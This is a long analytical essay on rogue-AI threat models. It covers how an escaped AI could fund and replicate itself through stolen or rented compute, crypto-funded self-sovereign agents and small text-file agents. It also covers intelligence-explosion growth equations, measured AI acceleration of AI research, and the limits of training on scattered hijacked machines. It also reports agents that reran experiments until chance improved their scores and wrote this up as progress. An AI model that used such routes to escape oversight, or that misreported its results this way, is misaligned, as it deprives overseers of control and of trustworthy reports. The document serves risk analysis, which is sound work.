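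Starting would still be expensive. Sixty-four chips at 2 dollars an hour each cost about 92,000 dollars a month, and the system needs that money before its first copy can do any work. Many copies can then share the same chips, so with 100 copies running, each costs about 920 dollars a month. Because the strongest models are hard to run in small numbers but quite cheap per copy in large ones, a system that starts with a big theft has an advantage over one that starts with odd jobs.

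Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute made a related objection to Sabin. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at almost no cost to its operator, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the compute to run it. If the model is commercial, its provider can watch for abuse and cut the swarm off. If the model is open, the attacker has to pay for compute. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash", which defenders have never had on ordinary botnets.

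Lee is right about the two constraints, but a thief can make someone else pay. A hijacked server with eight chips adds 384 dollars a day to its owner's cloud bill at the same price. A small company might not notice until the end of the month, but a company that watches its spending would notice the next morning. Stolen compute is free to the thief but short-lived, so a system that relied on it would have to keep finding more.

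Both objections also weaken as models get cheaper to run. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from country to country in Palisade's demonstration, needs only one chip. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs 1,440 dollars a month today would cost 160 dollars a month after one year. Newer hardware weakens the objections too. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

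Much of the fall in the cost of running AI comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones. A criminal can switch to a newer model, but a rogue AI trying to multiply copies of itself can't, because the new model has different weights and may behave differently. The rogue AI would have to train a smaller version of itself or remain expensive to run.

### A population that pays its own way

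Instead of stealing compute, an AI system could earn enough to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps itself running indefinitely on its own income, without human involvement, and divides the progression toward it into four levels. At the first level, an ordinary agent depends on a sponsor for its accounts and computing, and stops when the sponsor stops paying. At the second, the agent holds its own funds, usually in cryptocurrency, and covers its own costs, but it still runs in one place and stops if the host closes its account. At the third, it copies itself elsewhere faster than people remove the copies. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own tools and strategies as conditions change.

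Such an agent needn't be hostile. Someone might launch it to make money, or as an experiment, and then lose interest while it kept running. Qu and colleagues discuss several ways of dividing the earnings. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them from multiplying by withdrawing the money. If each copy has its own wallet, nobody has that control, and the agents would be rogue in the sense used here even if they only wrote advertisements.

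The second level depends on a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the income the agent can expect over some period, such as a month. The costs on the right are running the model, paying for outside software, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. If the agent's income exceeds these costs, it can spend the surplus on another copy of itself.

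Suppose that a copy costs 1,440 dollars a month to run, which is the price of one chip at 2 dollars an hour for 30 days, and that it earns 2,000 dollars. Each month it has 560 dollars left, or 39 percent of what another copy costs. If every copy spends its whole surplus this way, the population after t months is

N(t) = N(0) × (income / cost)^t

If each copy earns 2,000 dollars a month and costs 1,440 dollars a month to run, the population grows by 39 percent a month (2,000 / 1,440 = 1.39), and 100 copies become a million in about 28 months. If each copy earns 10,000 dollars a month, the population multiplies by almost seven every month and reaches a million in about 5 months.

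These inputs are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them, as a few variations show:

| Monthly income per copy | Monthly cost per copy | Growth per month | From 100 copies to a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | $1,440 | 39% | 28 months |
| $10,000 | $1,440 | 594% | 5 months |
| $2,000 | $720, if running costs halve | 178% | 9 months |
| $2,000 | $1,872, if chip prices rise by 30% | 7% | Almost 12 years |
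| $1,500, if others freeze a quarter of the income | $1,440 | 4% | Almost 19 years |

A price rise as large as the one in early 2026 would turn two years into twelve. A population that barely earns more than its costs is fragile, while one that earns several times its costs could withstand a lot of interference.

There is little evidence about how much agents can earn. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars in a week, which averages 1.19 dollars an hour around the clock. With that income, an agent would barely break even on a model they cite that costs about a dollar an hour to run, and it would go bankrupt if the model cost 2 dollars an hour. In a test built from real freelance projects, the best agents completed only 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard, but that result is from 2025 and is a poor guide to current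 models. Qu and colleagues point out that no good benchmark measures income and running costs together. In February, Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) described swarms of agents as still expensive and exhausting to run, even for enthusiastic early adopters.

The formula assumes that the millionth copy earns as much as the hundredth, which is almost certainly false. For a million copies to earn 2,000 dollars a month each, they would have to take 24 billion dollars a year from customers or victims. If their only income were METR's figure of 5 percent of the email fraud market, again taken as 300 million dollars a year, average earnings would fall to the break-even point at about 17,000 copies, and growth would stop. The population could move into other kinds of crime or legal work, but each of those has a limit too.

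Competition would reduce earnings in lawful work even sooner. *The agentic clusterfuck*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical open-source agent that covers its compute costs and makes a modest profit. It argues that the value of labour is relative. Anyone can run the same model, and a company with cheaper chips and a good reputation can do the same job for less. When running costs fall, they fall for everyone, so prices fall too. The row in the table where costs halve and income stays the same could therefore describe only a short period. Crime offers some protection from honest competitors, but human criminals can use the same agents.

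Banks and card companies can also freeze accounts or block payments, so these agents would prefer cryptocurrency, which is controlled by whoever has the key. But the agent still has to spend the money. Qu and colleagues describe a growing number of services that accept cryptocurrency for model use and computing, and those services can refuse a customer. Making it hard for a rogue AI to buy large amounts of compute would probably be easier than preventing all the crimes that might pay for it.

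A system that is very good at hacking might not need to grow by reinvesting its earnings. In February 2025 thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. That sum would rent about 87,000 chips for a year at 2 dollars an hour. One theft of that size would replace about 20 months of growth at 39 percent. Spending the money unnoticed would take time, though, because the whole industry would be looking for it.

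### What gets copied, and how many machines can host it

An AI agent could also copy itself without carrying model weights, which would make the copy much smaller. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, starts from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in its text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which contain its character, instructions and notes. The program is free to download and uses a model that a company provides over the internet. To reproduce, an agent only has to copy its text files to another server and start the program there.

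The agent, including its history and other notes, would take up perhaps one megabyte, about a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that an ordinary home connection could upload it in about a second. Almost any server can run it, including some that hosting companies offer for free. The files change as the agent adds to them, so the versions best at persisting and spreading would become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.

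Such an agent can't copy the model it depends on. Every step it takes goes through a provider that could refuse the request, and if the provider recognises the pattern, it can stop all the copies at once. The agent might then switch to another provider, but at present only the most capable models can keep a long-running agent going. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are costly and hard to eradicate but don't threaten civilisation. That seems right while developers control the best models, but it is less reassuring for open models. Import AI (2026) argues that once open models are good enough to support such agents, control through commercial platforms "drops to zero" and the agents will spread as far as the available compute allows.

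Self-funding is a separate property, which either kind of agent could have. The three forms compare as follows:

| Form | What it has to copy | What it runs on | What limits its numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model with its own weights | 60 gigabytes to several terabytes | From one AI chip to more than 60 linked together | Chips it can seize or rent |
| Text-file agent | About 50 kilobytes | Almost any server, plus a paid model service | How much use providers will allow |
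| Self-funding agent | Either of the above | Either of the above | Income and running costs, then the limit of the form it takes |

The supply of chips would limit a model with its own weights long before the growth formula did. A million copies with an H100 each would need about as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the world could hold a rogue AI to 1 percent of the chips running at that time, the AI would have 160,000 chips. Starting from 100 copies and growing at 39 percent a month, it would reach that limit in about 22 months. After that, it could grow only if the total supply of chips grew or if it fitted more copies onto each chip. If each set of weights needed 64 chips, the same 160,000 chips would hold 2,500 sets, each of which could run many copies.

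Text-file agents have plenty of servers to run on, so their number is limited by how many tokens the models behind them can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The rate is lower when requests contain a lot of text, as they usually do for long-running agents. If each agent uses 50 tokens a second, the low estimate allows 10 million agents using all of this capacity, or 100,000 using 1% of it. Those 100,000 would look like ordinary paying customers, so a provider might take some time to identify them.

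If a self-funding agent earned only slightly more than it spent, money would probably be the first limit on its growth, since a rise in chip prices or a few frozen accounts could stop it at a few thousand copies. If its earnings were very large, it would first run short of chips or access to model services.

A rogue AI could also combine these forms. It might run a few hundred copies of a strong model on chips rented under false names, and leave routine work to thousands of text-file agents on ordinary paid accounts. Providers could close those accounts in an afternoon, but the copies on the rented chips would keep running and could open new accounts.

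## How fast an AI system could improve itself

A rogue AI that rents more chips can run more copies of itself, but each copy is only as capable as the model that escaped. People who expect a catastrophe within hours usually assume that the system would set its copies to work on AI research, use the results to improve itself, and then do the next round of research better and faster.

### The case for hours

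The British mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still.

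This argument doesn't establish how fast the improvement would be, since each new machine might take ten years to design and build. Each improvement might also be smaller than the last. If the first new machine gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the speed of self-improvement depended on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter a system gets when it uses its current intelligence to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows exponentially if each causes slightly more than one.

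Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago, which is a short time for natural selection. Yet only humans have farms, cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky concluded that fairly small improvements to a mind can make an enormous difference to what it achieves, and that such improvements don't become drastically harder to find near the human level.

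He also pointed out that nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles per second. A mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, so its research need not take as long as human research.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from his ratio of optimization power (the effort going into improvement) to recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving). He expected low recalcitrance partly because of a possible "hardware overhang". If the right software arrives late, there will already be enough computers to run a huge number of copies. This is less plausible now than in 2014, when Bostrom wrote, because the leading models already use as much compute as their developers can buy. An efficient new design could still create an overhang by letting the same chips do far more.

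### Hanson's and Christiano's replies

Robin Hanson's main reply to Yudkowsky, in a 2008 blog debate, was that technology usually advances through many small improvements that people in different places make and then trade or copy, and rarely through one team's breakthrough. People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years, and no single group has overtaken the rest of the world that way. To do so, an AI system would have to improve faster than everyone else combined, while they were using AI too. Hanson also thought that a capable mind needs a lot of detailed knowledge, which takes time to collect.

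Yudkowsky answered that the human brain stayed much the same throughout that history. People improved their tools and institutions, but they couldn't redesign their own brains. An AI system could redesign itself, and its copies could share every improvement at once without having to trade for it. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind that learned only from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had defeated a human champion.

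AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for fast self-improvement than it looks. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate unlimited practice without interacting with the outside world. People also wrote its learning method, and the program did not change it. Later language models don't fully match either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's view. They need vast amounts of human writing and compute, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, but a few general models now outperform thousands of specialised programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

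Paul Christiano made a different objection in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. Developers will use the mediocre one, which will speed up research a little. By the time the excellent system exists, it will be competing with a world that is already moving fast.

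Christiano also doubted the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that natural selection had not favoured scientific or engineering ability in chimpanzees, so large, easy gains in those abilities could go unused until selection happened to favour them. AI companies aim directly at useful abilities, so they would take easy gains early. In the 2021 debate described above, Yudkowsky replied that companies overlook easy gains all the time, and that a weak early version of a technology may have little effect on the world before a much better one arrives.

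Christiano has been right so far about the order of events. AI has been speeding up AI research while people still direct the research, and the gains have been partial. But his argument doesn't imply any minimum length for what comes next.

### An equation for self-improvement

Economists who study research have an equation for this kind of feedback, and the current debate mostly uses some version of it:

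g = k · (A · C)^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that one chip can do, and it starts at 1. Its annual growth rate, as a fraction, is g, and C is compute. Total research effort is A times C, because more efficient software and more chips both allow more AI researchers to run at once.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them speeds up progress by only about 41 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24 percent. The constant k converts research effort into growth per year.

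This is close to Bostrom's ratio with exponents added. The effort is (A · C)^λ, and dividing by A^β accounts for the rising difficulty.

If C is fixed, the growth rate depends on A^(λ − β), so whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger. Researchers usually express this comparison as the returns to research, r = λ/β. If research effort doubles once, A can double r times before new ideas become so hard to find that growth returns to its old rate. When r is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and growth speeds up. When r is exactly 1, A doubles at regular intervals. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

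Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r is 1.5 and λ − β is 0.2. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − 0.2 · g₀ · t)^(−5)

The bracket reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, when t = 5/g₀. At its starting growth rate, A would double in 0.69/g₀, so it becomes infinite after about 7.2 times that initial doubling time. Each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite period.

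With an initial doubling time of six months, the runaway would come after about 3.6 years. Six months is a reasonable figure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year. That means a doubling every 7.6 months, and the runaway would come after about 4.5 years. Improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another threefold a year, which would shorten the doubling time to 3.8 months and bring the runaway after about 2.3 years.

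Finishing in ten hours would require an initial doubling time of about 1.4 hours, more than 3,000 times faster than six months. Stronger returns shorten the wait, but they matter less than the starting speed:

| Initial doubling time | Runaway if λ − β = 0.2 | If λ − β = 0.5 | If λ − β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 3.6 years | 17 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
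| 1 day | 7 days | 3 days | 35 hours |
| 1.4 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |

Growth in the slow case also looks sudden at the end, but most of it has already happened by then. In the 3.6-year example, A (software efficiency relative to the start) reaches 32 after 1.8 years, about 1,000 after 2.7 years, 100,000 after a little over 3.2 years, and about 300 quadrillion when the final ten hours begin. No real system would get that far, and one that did would have become dangerous long before.

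Believers in a fast takeoff reasonably point out that people still largely direct the research behind today's doubling times, and that a company that could fully replace its researchers with AI might increase its research effort enormously in a single step. With λ at 0.6, a hundredfold increase would make progress about 16 times as fast, cutting the initial doubling time from six months to about 11 days. The runaway would then come in less than three months instead of years. For it to come within hours, the initial doubling time would have to fall to 1.4 hours, which would take roughly 700,000 times the research effort.

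### What the equation leaves out

A growth equation no longer describes anything real when it reaches infinity. A given chip can perform only so many operations a second, and some tasks need a minimum number of them, so software efficiency has a limit. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. If only a 100-fold gain remains, growth might accelerate and then stop before the system far exceeds human ability.

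The returns to research probably won't stay constant either. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, a range from fading growth to a very strong explosion. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict years of progress in months, though researchers disagree widely. Even the fast forecasts in this literature mostly describe changes that take months.

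Efficiency is also a poor substitute for ability, because a thousand times as many average researchers might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would. But a system could use its efficiency gains to become smarter instead of running more copies of itself, and Forethought points out that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. The equation could therefore be wrong in either direction.

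Training also takes weeks or months, and the next model cannot start work until its training is far enough along. More efficient methods shorten a run of the same size, but developers have usually used the savings for larger runs. Some improvements, such as better tools, better instructions or faster code for running the model, need no new training. A foom lasting ten hours would have to come almost entirely from such improvements or from very short training runs.

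The equation holds compute fixed, but companies keep buying chips, which would speed the process up. Forethought estimates that compute for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a company with r below 1 could keep improving its software at a steady rate instead of slowing down.

### Whether experiments hold the process back

In the equation, compute matters only because AI researchers run on it. But they also use compute for experiments, such as training a small model with a new method to see whether the model learns better. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed amount of compute could have far more ideas than they could test.

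How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers join. Assuming that thinking and compute contribute equally at the start, the standard formula limits the speedup from unlimited thinking to 32 times with an elasticity of 0.83, four times with 0.67, and two times with 0.5. A fourfold limit would shorten a six-month doubling time to about six and a half weeks at best.

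Davidson and his colleagues doubt that the limit is so low, because many estimates of substitution come from other industries and may be poor evidence about AI research. Better researchers choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. The usual reply to this last point is that methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and the best models keep growing, the important experiments will still need a lot of computing power.

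In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily thinking could replace compute in AI research. When they measured the compute available for research, thinking appeared to replace it fairly easily, which would allow a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. When they used the same data to measure how many experiments at the size of the leading models this compute could support, they found that thinking could hardly replace compute at all, which nearly rules out such an explosion.

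In a later essay, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. For example, a company could give some of its teams much less compute and measure how much their progress slows.

OpenAI came close to running such a test by accident in August 2026, when it restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the compute allocated to training experiments with those models fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, which is consistent with compute being scarce. But total compute barely changed, so the episode doesn't show how much having less compute would slow research.

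This uncertainty affects the argument that catastrophic capability would take hours more than the argument that it would take months. A tenfold speed-up is within the loosest of the three limits above (32 times) but exceeds the other two. A 3,000-fold speed-up far exceeds all three and would require the AI system to replace almost all experiments with thinking.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

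Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

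METR (2026) points out that eight times the code might reflect a coding speed-up of at least 23 times, with researchers spending the time they save on other bottlenecks. Or coding might have sped up much less while each extra piece of code remained valuable. These explanations have quite different implications for research, and we can't tell from the number of lines which is correct.

Claude's progress was clearest on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4's average speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the 52 times figure doesn't mean real training would speed up that much, since the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test is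 also small. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's internal evaluation of this kind runs on ordinary processors, without AI chips.

In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between poor supervision and ideal training in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In a technical write-up, Anthropic suggested that thousands of such agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That would work only where the steps don't depend on each other and a computer can score the results.

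Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment by finding moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asking Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

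In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. METR spent 11 weeks checking Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work.

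*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how uncertain estimates of the current acceleration in AI development are. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

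A recent speed-up in AI progress may have causes other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures of ability, with progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That speed-up coincided with new training methods and more compute per answer, so METR's attempt to separate the causes matters more than the headline figure. If the twofold speed-up also applied to software efficiency, an initial doubling time of six months would fall to three, and the runaway in the earlier example would come after about 22 months.

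### Where AI researchers still fail

Models have done much worse on tests of complete research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method comparable to one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

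Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and wrote up the results as real progress. This is a serious problem for self-improvement because a system that misjudges which changes work will build its successor on some that don't, and checking every result by hand removes much of the speed. Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still couldn't fully match it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too.

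In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

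The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. There were only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them, but repeating one project with a different model produced nearly all the same failures.

The results are mixed because agents do very well when a computer can score each attempt and poorly when someone has to judge whether a question is worth pursuing. People disagree about how much AI progress depends on that judgment. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and that agents already excel at incremental work. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the Kirgis study's researchers argue that improving on measurable tasks will make AI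 more efficient but won't lead to explosive progress.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, implies that the remaining human work strongly limits the speed of AI research until almost none of that work is left. If AI makes 80 percent of the research process 100 times as fast and the rest stays at human speed, the whole process goes less than 5 times as fast. At 95 percent it goes about 17 times as fast, and at 99 percent about 50 times. The last few steps of automation could therefore bring a larger jump than all the earlier ones, and anyone who extrapolates from today's modest speed-up could miss that jump.

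People still do much of the work of AI research. Although OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The gap is closing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

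OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a model had a better than 60 percent chance of fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Both timelines assume a company with vast data centres and staff who fix whatever breaks, which a rogue AI on scattered machines would not have.

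## Whether seized computers would make the system more capable

The growth estimates in the previous section apply to a developer that can train a new model whenever its research points to a better one. A rogue AI on hijacked or rented machines might be unable to do that, even with a lot of computing power. It could use extra machines to run more copies in parallel or let each copy reason for longer, and both would help immediately. But getting a better model normally requires training, which works badly on machines scattered across the internet.

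### What more copies and longer reasoning add

A thousand copies can do a thousand jobs at the same time, or make a thousand attempts at one hard problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 percent. A large number of copies could therefore reliably do things that a single copy almost never manages.

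However, the system must be able to tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy for a program that either runs or crashes, but hard for a research plan. The attempts also aren't independent, because copies of one model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. And even if they were independent, 10,000 attempts that each had a one-in-a-million chance of success would all fail 99 percent of the time.

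Longer reasoning can raise p itself, since models that work through problems step by step solve many they would otherwise get wrong. But the steps have to come in order, so adding machines doesn't speed them up much. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second needs more than two days to produce a chain of 10 million tokens, however many other copies are running.

Practice without training seems to improve a system less than one might expect. In Epoch AI's benchmark EBR-bench, models play a complex board game repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they struggle to learn from that experience. A system can write notes for its later attempts, but its weights stay the same.

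A better model can help far more than extra computing power. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) compare the cost of answering questions from a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. Part of that difference comes from pricing, but an operator who still had only o3 would have needed hundreds of times the budget to keep up.

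### Why scattered machines train badly

During training, many chips work on different examples in parallel. Each group of chips calculates how the weights should change, the groups average their results, and all start the next step from the same new weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips exchange updates several times a second.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research, lists three conditions that ordinary training relies on: very fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one owner. A rogue AI's machines would probably meet none of them.

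The biggest obstacle is the speed of the links between computers. If the model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 100 megabits a second would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to send it. A data-centre link carrying 50 gigabytes a second would take 40 seconds, and a data centre has many such links working in parallel.

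Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that took about 235,000 updates to train. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, and with nothing done to reduce the traffic, each update would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

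Memory is the next obstacle. A machine training a model has to store the weights, the proposed changes to them, and a running record of earlier changes, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 H100s, before it processes any training examples. A gaming computer can hold only a small part of such a model.

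Machines also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Avraham and colleagues. Meta owned those chips and could replace broken ones with spares. Hijacked machines would drop out much more often, because their owners switch them off, reinstall their software or discover the intruder. When one machine drops out, ordinary training software stops the whole run and restarts from the last saved version.

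### Training that exchanges less

Researchers have found ways round much of this, mostly by making the machines communicate less often and send less each time. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps before it contacts the others. If R sites start from the weights θ and site r ends with θ_r, the shared model becomes

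θ_new = θ − α · average of (θ − θ_r) over the R sites

When α is 1, the new weights are the average of the weights at all the sites. Epoch AI reports that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold.

The loss grows with the number of sites, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, Epoch AI calculates, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

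Later methods also compress what the sites send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded them to two bits, and saved what it had left out for later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. In the trillion-parameter example, the same compression would cut the upload from 44 hours to about 36 minutes. (The saving there is only 73-fold, because the example starts from two bytes per parameter instead of four.)

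Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. In each round, up to 20 participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so communication over slow links took up only about 5 percent of the time. The finished model performs roughly as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that a botnet could do the same. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips. An average of only 17 participants contributed at a time, so the run in effect linked a few small data centres over the internet.

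The Pluralis run came closer to using ordinary computers. Avraham and colleagues divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, so that no machine had to hold all of it. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics chips, helped train it. The run kept going even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, about one departure every hour and a half. It was 63 percent as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

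Pluralis had advantages that a rogue AI would lack. The contributors wanted the run to succeed, and the company ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and kept at least four of its machines in every other stage. In smaller tests, training got worse once fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging. If a hijacked graphics chip ran at full load for 40 days, its owner might also notice the heat, the slowdown in other tasks and the higher electricity bill.

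Open participation also lets strangers send useless or harmful changes, so the Covenant run tested whether contributions improved the model before including them. Defenders who regained one machine in a rogue AI's network could use it to damage the AI's model in the same way, unless the system ran similar checks.

The table compares these runs with two runs in data centres. For every internet-trained model except Pluralis-8B, the number of operations comes from the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

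| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
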